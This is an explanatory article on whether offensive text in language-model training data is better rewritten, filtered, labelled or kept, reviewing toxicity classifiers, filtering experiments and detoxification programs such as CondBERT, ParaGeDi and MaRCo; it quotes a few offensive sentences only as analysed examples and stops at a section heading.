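# Rewriting offensive training text instead of discarding it

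## What does it mean to rewrite offensive training text?

Rewriting offensive training text is a way to prepare the data a language model learns from. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human writing, much of it from the web, and some of that writing contains insults, slurs and hateful claims. Developers have usually deleted these passages, which is called removal or filtering. In rewriting, a second language model, the rewriter, replaces each passage with a civil version meant to say the same thing, so that the new model gets the information without the abuse.

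### How a model learns from text

Training software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and gives a probability to every token that could follow. The software compares this forecast with the token that does follow, and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that this token would have been slightly more probable. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂, … the quantity it tries to make small is the loss

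L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) + …]

The loss is low when the model gave high probability to what the writer wrote. Some models, such as Google's BERT from 2018, instead predict hidden words within a sentence, but they learn by the same kind of correction.

A mild invented example is the sentence "Only a moron would miss that the bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through." The training procedure doesn't distinguish the fact from the insult, so the correction at "rusted" moves the model a little towards a fact about a bridge, and the correction at "moron" moves it a little towards insulting people who have missed something.

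The first and longest stage of this training is pretraining. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model, says that its developers started with 252.6 billion web documents and had 38.7 billion left after filtering by web address, length, repetition and language. Nobody can read that much, so programs do the sorting. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a much smaller, chosen set of texts, often instructions paired with good answers. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), lists toxicity filtering as a usual step in preparing pretraining data, after the removal of low-quality text and duplicates.

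The reason for that step is that models reproduce what they have learned. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five models the openings of about 100,000 sentences from the web and generated 25 continuations for each. Even after a harmless opening, the chance of at least one toxic continuation ranged from 44% to 60%, depending on the model. They then trained one of the models, GPT-2, further on about 150,000 documents. Its chance of a toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% with non-toxic documents and rose to 77% with toxic ones. These models are long obsolete, but *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports a similar dependence on data. A model's toxicity after pretraining kept rising as the experimenters mixed more posts from 4chan, an anonymous message board, into a clean corpus. However, removing toxic text also has drawbacks, which make rewriting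 attractive.

### What counts as toxic

Toxic text here means text that people or classifiers judge to be insulting, hateful or obscene. These judgements vary between people and between classifiers. A toxicity classifier is a program that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Its makers collect comments, have people label them, and train the program to predict the labels.

The best-known classifier is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has run since 2017. Jigsaw defines toxicity as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that the people who labelled the training comments used a looser rule, which counted a comment as toxic if it was either rude or likely to drive people out. Of the 241 papers in their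 review, 29 used the service to filter training data.

Perspective returns a score between 0 and 1, so a developer who uses it as a filter picks a threshold τ and flags every text x whose score s(x) is at least τ. If the bridge sentence scores 0.7, a filter flags it at a threshold of 0.5, which Gehman and colleagues used, but not at 0.9. There is no standard threshold. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) filtered a set of training novels with thresholds of 0.6 for toxic and obscene content and 0.2 for explicit content, which removed 0.6% of passages. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a multilingual Swiss model, instead removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each of nine languages. This rule removes the same share of documents from a language regardless of how toxic its web pages are overall.

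A high toxicity threshold produces few false positives but misses much of the toxic text. *Civil Rephrases Of Toxic Texts With Self-Supervised Transformers* (Laugier, Pavlopoulos et al., 2021) kept only toxic sentences scoring above 0.9, to get clear cases. Its classifier had a precision of 0.95, meaning that 95% of what it flagged was toxic according to human raters, but a recall of 0.38, so it missed 62% of the toxic text.

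A Perspective score can also overstate the chance that a text is toxic. Gehman and colleagues treated the score as a probability, but Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw fitted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic, which no real corpus resembles. Suppose that 90% of the texts scoring 0.9 in that collection are toxic, or odds of 9 to 1. In a corpus where only 3% of texts are toxic, the odds fall to 9 × 0.03/0.97, or about 0.28 to 1, so a text with the same score has about a 22% chance of being toxic.

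Perspective has other weaknesses as a measure of toxicity. It scores only the first 501 characters of a text, so it misses insults further down a long page. It doesn't account for who is speaking to whom. Early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw also retrained the model without version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the RealToxicityPrompts sentences in which about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way. The service ends on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements after that.

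Other developers use graded scales. *Toxicity of the Commons* (Arnett, Jones and colleagues, 2024) rates text from 0 to 3 on violence and on four kinds of bias, based on race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability. Text that mentions a stereotype or a violent act objectively scores 0, and text that promotes hatred or calls for violence scores 3. The annotators did not raise a score for offensive words alone. The bridge sentence would probably score 0 on all five dimensions because it attacks no group, although a classifier trained on rude comments may well flag it.

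### How much toxic text there is

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) ran Detoxify, a freely available toxicity classifier, and a separate hate speech detector on two corpora and counted the flagged sentences. The first is the BabyLM corpus, 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, speech to children and similar material, which researchers use to train small models cheaply. The second, about 30 times as large, is their reconstruction of the books and Wikipedia articles that Google used to train BERT.

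| Corpus | Sentences flagged as toxic | Sentences flagged as hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| BabyLM | 3.12% | 0.55% |
| BERT (rebuilt) | 0.95% | 0.34% |

In the BabyLM corpus, 3.39% of sentences had at least one of the two flags, which is roughly 200,000 sentences at an average of 16 words each. The rate is surprising for a corpus modelled on what a child hears, and Trhlik and colleagues suspected their classifiers were oversensitive. They read 200 flagged sentences and found the vast majority toxic, with slurs or very aggressive wording. One of the milder examples was about people who "don't want to look like morons". This check doesn't measure how many toxic sentences the classifiers missed.

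Figures for web text are of the same order. Gehman and colleagues found that 2.1% of documents in one web corpus and 4.3% in another had a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) excluded 2.9 million documents from a Portuguese corpus for toxicity, about 0.8% of the total, and kept 372 million. The disputed text is a small share of the data, but at the scale of pretraining it is still a very large amount of writing. These percentages do not show which corpus is cleaner, because the units, classifiers and thresholds all differ.

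### Five things to do with one sentence

The bridge sentence makes four claims that can be true or false: the bridge closed, it closed in 2019, the deck had rusted through, and the rust was the reason. These claims are its propositional content. Its tone is the attitude it conveys beyond them, in this case contempt for anyone who does not know. The sentence also suggests that the matter is obvious, which is partly a claim and partly an attitude.

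| Option | What the model is trained on | Facts that survive | Attitudes that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Nothing | None | None |
| Masking | "Only a [masked] would miss that the bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through." | Closure, year, cause | Scorn, without the word for it; obviousness |
| Rewriting | "The bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through." | Closure, year, cause | None |
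| Recontextualising | "The bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through. One commenter insulted people who did not know this. Insults of that kind discourage others from asking." | Closure, year, cause, and the fact that someone was insulting | Contempt, as something reported; disapproval, newly added |
| Keeping with a label | "[Offensive language] Only a moron would miss that the bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through." | Closure, year, cause | Contempt and obviousness, with a warning |

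How much information a filter destroys depends on whether it removes single sentences or whole documents. A sentence filter removes only the offensive remark about the bridge. Most web filters remove whole documents, so the model also loses the civil sentences around the remark. This loss matters little if a hundred other pages report the closure, but it matters a lot if the comment was the only record of why the bridge closed.

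Masking keeps nearly all the wording but leaves a gap, and a program that fills the gap can create a new claim. If it fills the gap with "tourist", the sentence "Only a tourist would miss that the bridge closed" is civil enough but implies something about tourists that the writer never said. The system that Laugier and colleagues built made this kind of change when it turned "dubya was a moron", about George W. Bush, into "dubya was a republican".

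*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the aim of rewriting as finding a new text y that passes a test, h(y) = 1, while keeping its distance from the original, Δ(x, y), as small as possible. Here the test is that y is not toxic. The difficulty is in defining distance. If distance means the number of changed words, masking changes less than the plain sentence in the table. If it means changed claims, the plain sentence does very well, unless the obviousness counts as a claim, in which case "It is plain that the bridge closed in 2019 because the deck had rusted through" is closer to the original.

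Recontextualising goes beyond the smallest possible change by adding explanation, warning or moral framing that the original lacked. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, give the example of a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. Their rewriter turned it into a conversation in which a parent explains to a child that lynchings were a painful part of the country's history. The opening exchange omits the city and the year, describes the postcard as "from a long time ago", and has the victims hanging from trees, which the original caption does not mention. The caption was not rude, but Maini and colleagues score text from 0 to 5 for harm in a broad sense, including dangerous advice and disturbing subjects, so some of the text they rewrite is offensive because of its subject rather than its tone.

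Labeling offensive text leaves it unchanged but is meant to change what the model does with it. Gehman and colleagues tested an early version. During further training, they put a toxic or non-toxic marker in front of each document, and then they started generation from the non-toxic marker. This reduced the chance of a toxic continuation after harmless openings only slightly, from 48% to 44%. Maini and colleagues insert a tag at harmful passages during pretraining itself, and later choose continuations that make the tag unlikely.

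### From comment moderation to training data

Rewriting began as a tool for online discussion. *Fighting Offensive Language on Social Media with Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (Melnyk, dos Santos and Padhi, 2018) proposed it as an alternative to blocking posts from Twitter and Reddit. A system could show readers a polite version of an offensive message, or offer writers an acceptable version before they posted. A classifier labelled the paper's rewrites inoffensive more than 99% of the time, often because the system had replaced every swearword with the same harmless word, as in "what a big circus this is". The system could remove offensive words, but it couldn't fix messages that used ordinary words to offend.

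Better systems followed. In *Towards A Friendly Online Community*, Tran, Zhang and Soleymani (2020) aimed to produce more fluent replacements for profane comments. Laugier and colleagues trained their system on comments from news sites, with the aim of suggesting civil wording before a comment was posted. *Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* (2021) introduced two methods, one that paraphrases the whole sentence and one that replaces toxic words with inoffensive synonyms.

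Researchers began rewriting offensive text in training corpora around 2024. Arnett and colleagues worked with public-domain books and newspapers, many from the 18th and 19th centuries, where replacement text is scarce and old prejudices are common. They proposed keeping mildly toxic passages with a content warning and rewriting the worst. Maini and colleagues followed in 2025 with more than 100 billion tokens of recontextualised web text, and Jiang and colleagues presented their work as extending detoxification beyond moderation to dataset preparation. This shift removed a safeguard, because a commenter can refuse a suggested wording, but people who write web pages never see how their sentences were rewritten. At this volume, hardly anyone else does either.

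## What happens to a model when toxic text is removed, or left in?

Removing toxic text makes a model less likely to produce it, but also worse at predicting toxic language and often worse at recognising it. The filters also discard harmless writing, including a disproportionate amount by and about minorities. Rewriting shares some of these drawbacks, since it replaces the original insults with civil versions.

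### Address lists, word lists and classifiers

*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers remove text by web address, by word or by classifier score. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention any filter for harmful text, so most of what outsiders know about removal comes from openly documented corpora.

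An address list names websites to skip. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes OSCAR, a web corpus whose filter for adult pages is based on a list that schools use to control internet access. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries. Some cover social networks where users can post adult material, so a developer who drops every listed site also loses the ordinary posts on those networks. An address list also misses abusive comments under an article on a reputable news site.

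The best-studied case of filtering by word list is C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a collection of English web pages from April 2019. Its makers discarded every page that contained any entry from a public list of "dirty, naughty, obscene, or otherwise bad words". Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, published the corpus with and without this filter. The filter removed 8% of the documents (from 395 million to 365 million) but 21% of the tokens (from 198 billion to 156 billion). The discarded pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, against about 430 for the rest, as one would expect, because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues classed only about 31% of the discarded documents as sexual.

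Word lists also match harmless phrases. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran two of them over sentences that named a person, taken from web pages crawled in August 2024. The most frequent matches for the list used in C4 included "dick", which is also a man's name. The most frequent matches for a list of hate speech terms included "married to" and "of white". Both lists also miss abuse written in ordinary words.

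A classifier takes the whole wording into account, so in principle it can catch an insult made of ordinary words. But classifiers differ in what they flag. On the same sentences, Perspective API flagged 459 at a threshold of 0.8, profanity-check flagged 2,155, and a classifier used for the open corpus Dolma flagged 2,649. Profanity-check matched only 36% of the Dolma classifier's choices. The text removed from a corpus therefore depends heavily on which classifier the developer uses.

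All three methods have trouble with text that only mentions a slur, such as a history of the word, a court report or a victim's account of being called it. A word list cannot distinguish mention from use. Classifiers can do better if their makers label examples for the difference. *Towards Safer Pretraining*, from 2025, sorts harmful web pages by intent into "topical" and "toxic" ones, and also presents a filter called HarmFormer. A filter that makes this distinction reliably could keep a history of a slur and remove pages that use it as an insult.

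### Text by and about minorities

Word lists and classifiers wrongly flag text by or about minorities more often than other text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, give two reasons why classifiers do this. Many of the people who label comments don't know African-American English and mistake it for rudeness. Also, a lot of abuse is aimed at minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

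Word lists have a similar effect for a simpler reason. Some of the listed words are ordinary vocabulary for the people whose text is removed. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's word filter disproportionately removed text in African-American English and text about LGBTQ+ people, and that terms for sexual orientation were affected most.

Filtering can also remove mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. In the test by Stranisci and Hardmeier, the C4 word list removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Part of this gap comes from the filter working as intended, since the most common occupation among the removed Western women was pornographic actor. The gap also depends on the filter, since Perspective API removed nearly equal shares, 0.13% for Western women and 0.11% for Western men. These figures cover only mentions of people well known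 enough to have an entry in Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, so they do not measure how much writing by women is removed.

Xu and colleagues also measured what biased toxicity labels do to a model, although they did not remove anything from pretraining data. They applied four techniques for reducing toxic output to GPT-2, which had already been trained. One was further training on non-toxic comments, and the other three used a classifier or a second model to steer or screen GPT-2's output. Their main measure was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token and is higher when the text is harder for the model to predict. Under one of the steering techniques, perplexity roughly doubled on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and rose by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned a minority. Another steering technique has adjustable strength. Before any steering,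 GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English, and at the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

### Training on filtered text, 2021 to 2023

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored the documents in C4, a pretraining dataset, with Perspective API and made three filtered versions, each without the documents that scored above a different toxicity threshold. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on each version for the same number of steps. They then used the RealToxicityPrompts test to measure how often at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt was toxic.

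| Documents removed | Share of C4 kept | Toxic continuation after a harmless opening | Toxic continuation after a toxic opening | Loss on the least toxic text | Loss on the most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| Score above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Score above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| Score above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

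Filtering worked, and the mildest filter brought a large part of the improvement, but also more than half of the increase in loss on toxic text. Loss on clean text barely changed. On toxic text, the rise in loss from 2.62 to 3.52 means that the (geometric) average probability the model gave the next token fell from about 7% to about 3%. Training on filtered text therefore makes a model much worse at predicting toxic text, which is desirable if the model is used to write but not if it is used to moderate.

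The strictest filter did more general harm. The model trained on its output predicted C4 about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. But this filter removed 78% of a corpus that the word list had already filtered, and few people would call most of the removed text toxic.

Welbl and colleagues then tested whether filtering affected some groups more than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.412 and 3.414. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic overall, but they increasingly disagreed with the Perspective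 classifier about the outputs that still scored high. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". Most of the outputs that Perspective rated as likely toxic after strong filtering were false alarms, so a developer who kept filtering to lower the score further would mainly have been removing harmless text.

Two years later, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, ran a larger set of experiments with 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters. They used a version of C4 without the word filter and the Pile, a collection of books, papers, code and web pages. They measured toxic output with RealToxicityPrompts and a test about identity groups, combining the two. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples of hate speech and offensive text, then tested how well it separated toxic from harmless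 text. They tested general knowledge with about 30 sets of questions. The figures below are for C4 and show the percentage change from the unfiltered model.

| Filter | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse: remove scores below 0.06 | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |
| Remove scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Remove scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
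| Remove scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Remove scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Remove scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

The inverse filter in the first row discards documents that score below 0.06. This removes the 8% that look least toxic and keeps everything else, including all the abuse. The model trained this way wrote more toxic text but recognised it better than any other C4 model on every test set. Longpre and colleagues recommend such a filter for building moderation tools.

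Some of these differences are small enough to be noise. On one of the recognition tests, the study gives the unfiltered C4 model a score of 91.2 in one place and 93.1 in another, and the inverse filter scored 93.2. The drop at the strictest threshold is more convincing, and filtering seems to have hurt recognition of difficult cases first. Nearly all of the drop comes from hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, where the score on the hardest set fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities, the score fell only from 91.1 to 90.2.

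The question-answering losses have several possible causes. One, which Longpre and colleagues point out, is that filtering makes the corpus smaller. Size can't be the whole explanation, because the inverse filter also removed 8% of the data and the scores went up. Another possible cause is that toxicity filters remove high-quality text. In both corpora, documents with high toxicity scores were longer than average and scored higher for quality than documents with low ones. Books scored high for both toxicity and quality, so a toxicity filter discards novels.

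The thresholds in this study also removed a lot of text that wasn't abusive. A threshold of 0.5 removed 24% of the data, whereas Welbl and colleagues found that only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or higher. The missing word filter removes only about 8% of documents, so its absence cannot explain the gap. Whatever the reason, a filter that discards a quarter of the data is mostly discarding ordinary pages, so the drop in question-answering scores is weak evidence that abusive text contains useful knowledge.

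The same experiments tested both a word list and a classifier on the Pile. The word list removed 29% of the data and cut toxic output by 28%. The classifier, with a threshold of 0.5, removed only 19% of the data and cut toxic output by almost as much, 27%.

Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, found that models did not get worse at recognizing toxic text when the toxic samples removed from their training data were replaced. They cut their corpus into samples of 2,000 tokens and replaced the 4% that scored 0.5 or more for toxicity with non-toxic ones. Across four models, the ability to detect offensive text from a few examples rose by 2.5% on average, and general benchmarks rose slightly. When they instead removed toxic documents without replacing them, detection fell by 8% and the benchmarks by 1%. This comparison rests on one pair of small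 models, and detection scores vary a lot. In a larger model, filtering with replacement raised the score by 11.5%. Still, the effects of removal may not all come from the absence of toxic words.

### Adding toxic text on purpose

By 2025 developers usually fine-tuned a model before releasing it, so its toxicity after fine-tuning mattered more than its toxicity straight after pretraining. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* tested whether toxic pretraining data makes a model's toxicity easier to reduce later. The researchers trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed 20 billion tokens of C4 plus a growing amount of 4chan, from 0% to 25% of the mix in steps of five points. They kept the amount of C4 fixed so that a loss of clean text could not explain any difference between the models. They trained each version twice, from different random starting points.

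The idea behind the experiment comes from how models store concepts. Inside a model, each token becomes a long list of numbers, and a concept such as toxicity corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those lists. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions cannot all be at right angles. The paper measures the overlap of concept i with its nearest neighbour as

E_i = max over j ≠ i of |v_i · v_j|

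where each v is a direction of length 1. The measure is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all others and 1 if it lies along the same line as another. In a toy model with 12 concepts and four dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data had a high overlap, and the overlap dropped sharply as the experimenters added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model that has seen little of it will store it tangled up with something else, and pushing the model away from toxicity will push it away from the other thing too.

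To check this in Olmo-1B, the experimenters trained a simple linear classifier, called a probe, on the output of each attention head, one of the small units that pass information between tokens, to tell toxic from harmless ToxiGen statements. Average accuracy was between 0.67 and 1.18 percentage points higher in the model with 25% 4chan than in the one with none. This small gain was larger among the most accurate heads, which are the ones that matter for steering. To steer the model, the experimenters shifted the output of the 30 most accurate heads away from the toxic direction while the model wrote. They also tried prompting the model for respectful output, ordinary fine-tuning on good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text as a check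 on general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
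| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The 4chan model was more toxic than the model trained on clean text without treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. Steering became more effective as the share of 4chan data rose to 10%. Above that, toxicity after steering rose again but stayed below that of the clean-text model. With fine-tuning and DPO, toxicity was lowest at 10% or 15%, depending on the test. The paper treats 10% as specific to a model and corpus of this size and advises developers to find their own figure.

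Part of the 4chan model's advantage disappears once the loss is taken into account. Strong steering of the clean model and medium steering of the 4chan model reduced general ability by about the same amount, with losses of 2.88 and 2.85. At those settings, the 4chan model was still far less toxic on ToxiGen, but the two were about equal on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 for the 4chan model and 13.3 for the clean model. Differences in loss are less likely to explain the DPO result, because the losses there were nearly identical. That result is also more practical, since DPO was already a common part of training. It did not require an extreme proportion of 4chan data either. With 5% 4chan data, DPO already reached 33.9 on ToxiGen and 19.9 on RealToxicityPrompts.

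The 4chan data did no visible harm to the model's general knowledge. Its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, stayed between 31% and 33%. But a model this small could hardly have shown any harm, because its scores were not far above the 25% that guessing would give.

### Keeping the text with a label

Labelling is meant to teach a model to recognise toxic text without imitating it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) calls its version conditional training. A scoring program gives each sentence or line a reward R(x), which is higher for less toxic text. If R(x) is at least a threshold t, the software puts a "good" marker in front of the text, and otherwise a "bad" marker. The model learns two distributions, p(x | good) and p(x | bad), from the same corpus. To get civil text, the developer starts generation from the good marker and sets the probability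 of both markers to zero so that the model cannot generate either one partway through.

A wrong score does less damage in conditional training than in filtering, because the model still trains on the sentence. But if a classifier marks harmless African-American English as bad, the model still learns to avoid the dialect when it writes under the good marker. Xu and colleagues expected models of this kind to inherit this bias. Ordinary text also lacks the markers, and the 2023 paper suggests this is why conditional training lowered general ability somewhat. Including some unmarked sentences in training probably helps.

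Prabhumoye and colleagues labelled training text with plain sentences instead of special markers. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before 90% of the samples with toxicity scores of 0.5 or more, and a matching non-toxic sentence before 90% of those below 0.1. They left samples with scores in between unchanged. When they later began each prompt with the non-toxic sentence, the probability of a toxic continuation was 61% lower than for an unlabelled model, compared with 17% lower for the filter with replacement. Without that sentence in the prompt, the labelled model was only a little better than the unlabelled one. They acknowledge that starting with the toxic sentence would produce toxic text just as readily. When they used numbers as labels instead, two fixed values of 0.1 and 0.5 reduced toxicity much more than exact scores did.

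The 4chan experiments of 2025 tested both variants as baselines on the clean corpus, C4, with less impressive results. Written instructions lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. The weak result may be because C4 contains little toxic text to label. *Safety Pretraining* continues this line of work with its tags.

Another way to show a model toxic text without teaching it to write any is to change the loss. The software keeps the whole passage in the model's input but skips the correction at the toxic tokens:

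L = −Σ m_t · log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), with m_t = 0 for toxic tokens and 1 for all others

In the sentence about the bridge, the model would not be trained to produce "moron", but it would still have to use the word to predict what follows. If someone replies "there's no need to be rude", the model can only predict the reply well by recognising the earlier comment as an insult. The method needs a classifier that works on single words or phrases, and it teaches the model little when no text follows the insult.

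### Which of these results count against rewriting

The objections about lost text don't apply to rewriting, because it keeps the document. The corpus doesn't shrink, long pages aren't discarded over a single bad word, and the novels stay in. In the closest experiment, Prabhumoye and colleagues replaced toxic samples with clean ones, and neither the model's knowledge nor its ability to recognize toxic text suffered. Rewriting should preserve knowledge at least as well, since the rewritten text covers the same subject as the original.

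The objections about unfamiliarity with toxic language apply fully to rewriting. A model that has read only civil versions has seen as few insults as one trained on filtered text, so it should also find them hard to predict and have trouble with the more devious kinds of hate speech. Later fine-tuning may not fully repair this. Longpre and colleagues gave every model labelled examples before testing recognition, and the strictly filtered one still did worse. The size of the loss depends on how much text the developer rewrites, and at thresholds of 0.5 and above it was under 2%. A rewriting pipeline also leaves in any toxic text its classifier misses, which limits both the benefits and the drawbacks of rewriting.

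The 4chan result poses the most serious problem for rewriting. If a model needs to see toxic text to store toxicity as a separate concept, rewriting will make its toxicity harder to remove later, even though there is less of it to begin with. However, the study did not test rewritten text. Recontextualised passages, which report that someone was insulting and explain why it hurt, might teach the concept without the toxic wording. Another option is to rewrite most of the flagged text and leave a small, labelled portion unchanged. A later section covers experiments that directly compare rewriting with removal in trained models.

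If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless post in African-American English, removing the post takes both its content and its dialect out of the corpus. A rewriter will probably keep the content but change the dialect to standard English. Rewriting can also damage a page that explains the history of a slur, because deleting the slur leaves an article that no longer names the word it is about.

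## How does a program rewrite an offensive sentence?

The earliest commonly used rewriting programs swap offensive words for harmless ones, and later programs write a whole new sentence. Swapping words keeps most of the original text but often changes the claim. Writing a new sentence can also soften hostility that doesn't depend on any single word, but it can change the facts. Researchers developed most of these methods on single comments of about a dozen words, with no surrounding page to check the meaning against.

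### Replacing words and steering a paraphrase

*Text Detoxification using Large Pre-trained Neural Models* presents two methods that later researchers usually compare with their own. One of them, CondBERT, uses BERT to replace toxic words. A simple classifier gives each word a toxicity weight. CondBERT hides the words with high weights, and BERT generates one or more words to fill each gap, with extra controls on the style and content of the replacement. According to *Methods for Detoxification of Texts for the Russian Language* (2021), the main advantage of this approach is that it needs no parallel data, which are pairs of a toxic sentence and a civil version of it. Hardly any such data existed in 2021.

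Like a word-list filter, CondBERT misses insults made of ordinary words. It can also reverse a sentence's meaning when it replaces a word, because BERT learned which words are plausible in a gap, and a word's opposite is often as plausible as its synonym. In *ParaDetox* (Logacheva, Dementieva and colleagues, 2022), CondBERT rewrote "your types of examples are idiotic" as "your types of examples are very interesting".

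The other method, ParaGeDi, starts from a paraphraser, a model that restates a sentence in new words. A second model scores how well each possible next token would fit civil text and how well it would fit toxic text. ParaGeDi combines the two roughly as

p(token) ∝ p_paraphraser(token) × p(civil | token)^w

where w sets how strongly style counts. Suppose the paraphraser gives "idiotic" a probability of 0.5 and "poor" 0.1, and the second model puts their chances of belonging to civil text at 0.02 and 0.9. With w = 1 the products are 0.01 and 0.09, so "poor" becomes nine times as likely as "idiotic".

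ParaGeDi can change a sentence's grammar and word order as well as its vocabulary, so it can also get harmless parts wrong. In the same tests, it turned a profane refusal, "i wont do what you tell me", into "I'll do what you say".

### Comparing a civil model with a toxic one

In *Detoxifying Text with MaRCo*, Hallinan, Liu and colleagues (2022) addressed this subtler kind of offence, such as "You'll be fine! Just talk like a white person". Their program, MaRCo, looks for it using two copies of a small language model. They trained one copy, the expert, on a million non-toxic comments and the other, the anti-expert, on 100,000 toxic ones.

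MaRCo hides each token of the sentence in turn and has both models predict it. If P⁺ is the expert's distribution over the vocabulary and P⁻ the anti-expert's, the distance between them is

d = ½ KL(P⁺‖P⁻) + ½ KL(P⁻‖P⁺), where KL(A‖B) = Σ A(x) log(A(x)/B(x))

The distance is zero when the predictions agree. MaRCo divides each token's distance by the sentence's average and masks the tokens whose result is above 1.2. Even a civil sentence will usually have a token more than 20% above its average, so the program needs a second step that can put harmless words back.

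That step works with logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before converting them into probabilities. The conversion, softmax, is p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). MaRCo chooses each token of the new sentence from

p = softmax(z + α₁z⁺ − α₂z⁻)

Here z comes from an ordinary base model that takes the original sentence as input and tends to copy it. The expert and anti-expert compute their logits, z⁺ and z⁻, from the masked version. If z⁺ and z⁻ differ only slightly for a masked token, the base model's logits decide the result and the original word returns, but if they differ strongly, a different word replaces it. Hallinan and colleagues set α₁ to 1.5 and α₂ to between 4.25 and 5, which gives avoiding toxic text much more weight than matching civil text.

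MaRCo lowered the average Perspective toxicity score of quotations from a blog where people report everyday slights from 0.27 to 0.14. CondBERT lowered it to 0.15 and ParaGeDi to 0.17. The scores are close, but human raters who compared pairs of rewrites chose MaRCo's as less toxic about twice as often as the other program's.

This kind of editing cannot always remove the offense and keep the meaning, as one of MaRCo's successes shows. A writer hates living somewhere because "There's so many black people around", and MaRCo deletes the word "black". The sentence becomes a complaint about crowding, which the writer never made. The writer's reason was itself racist, so no civil wording could preserve it without the racism. Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that toxic and non-toxic meaning are hard to separate.

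### Training on human-written pairs

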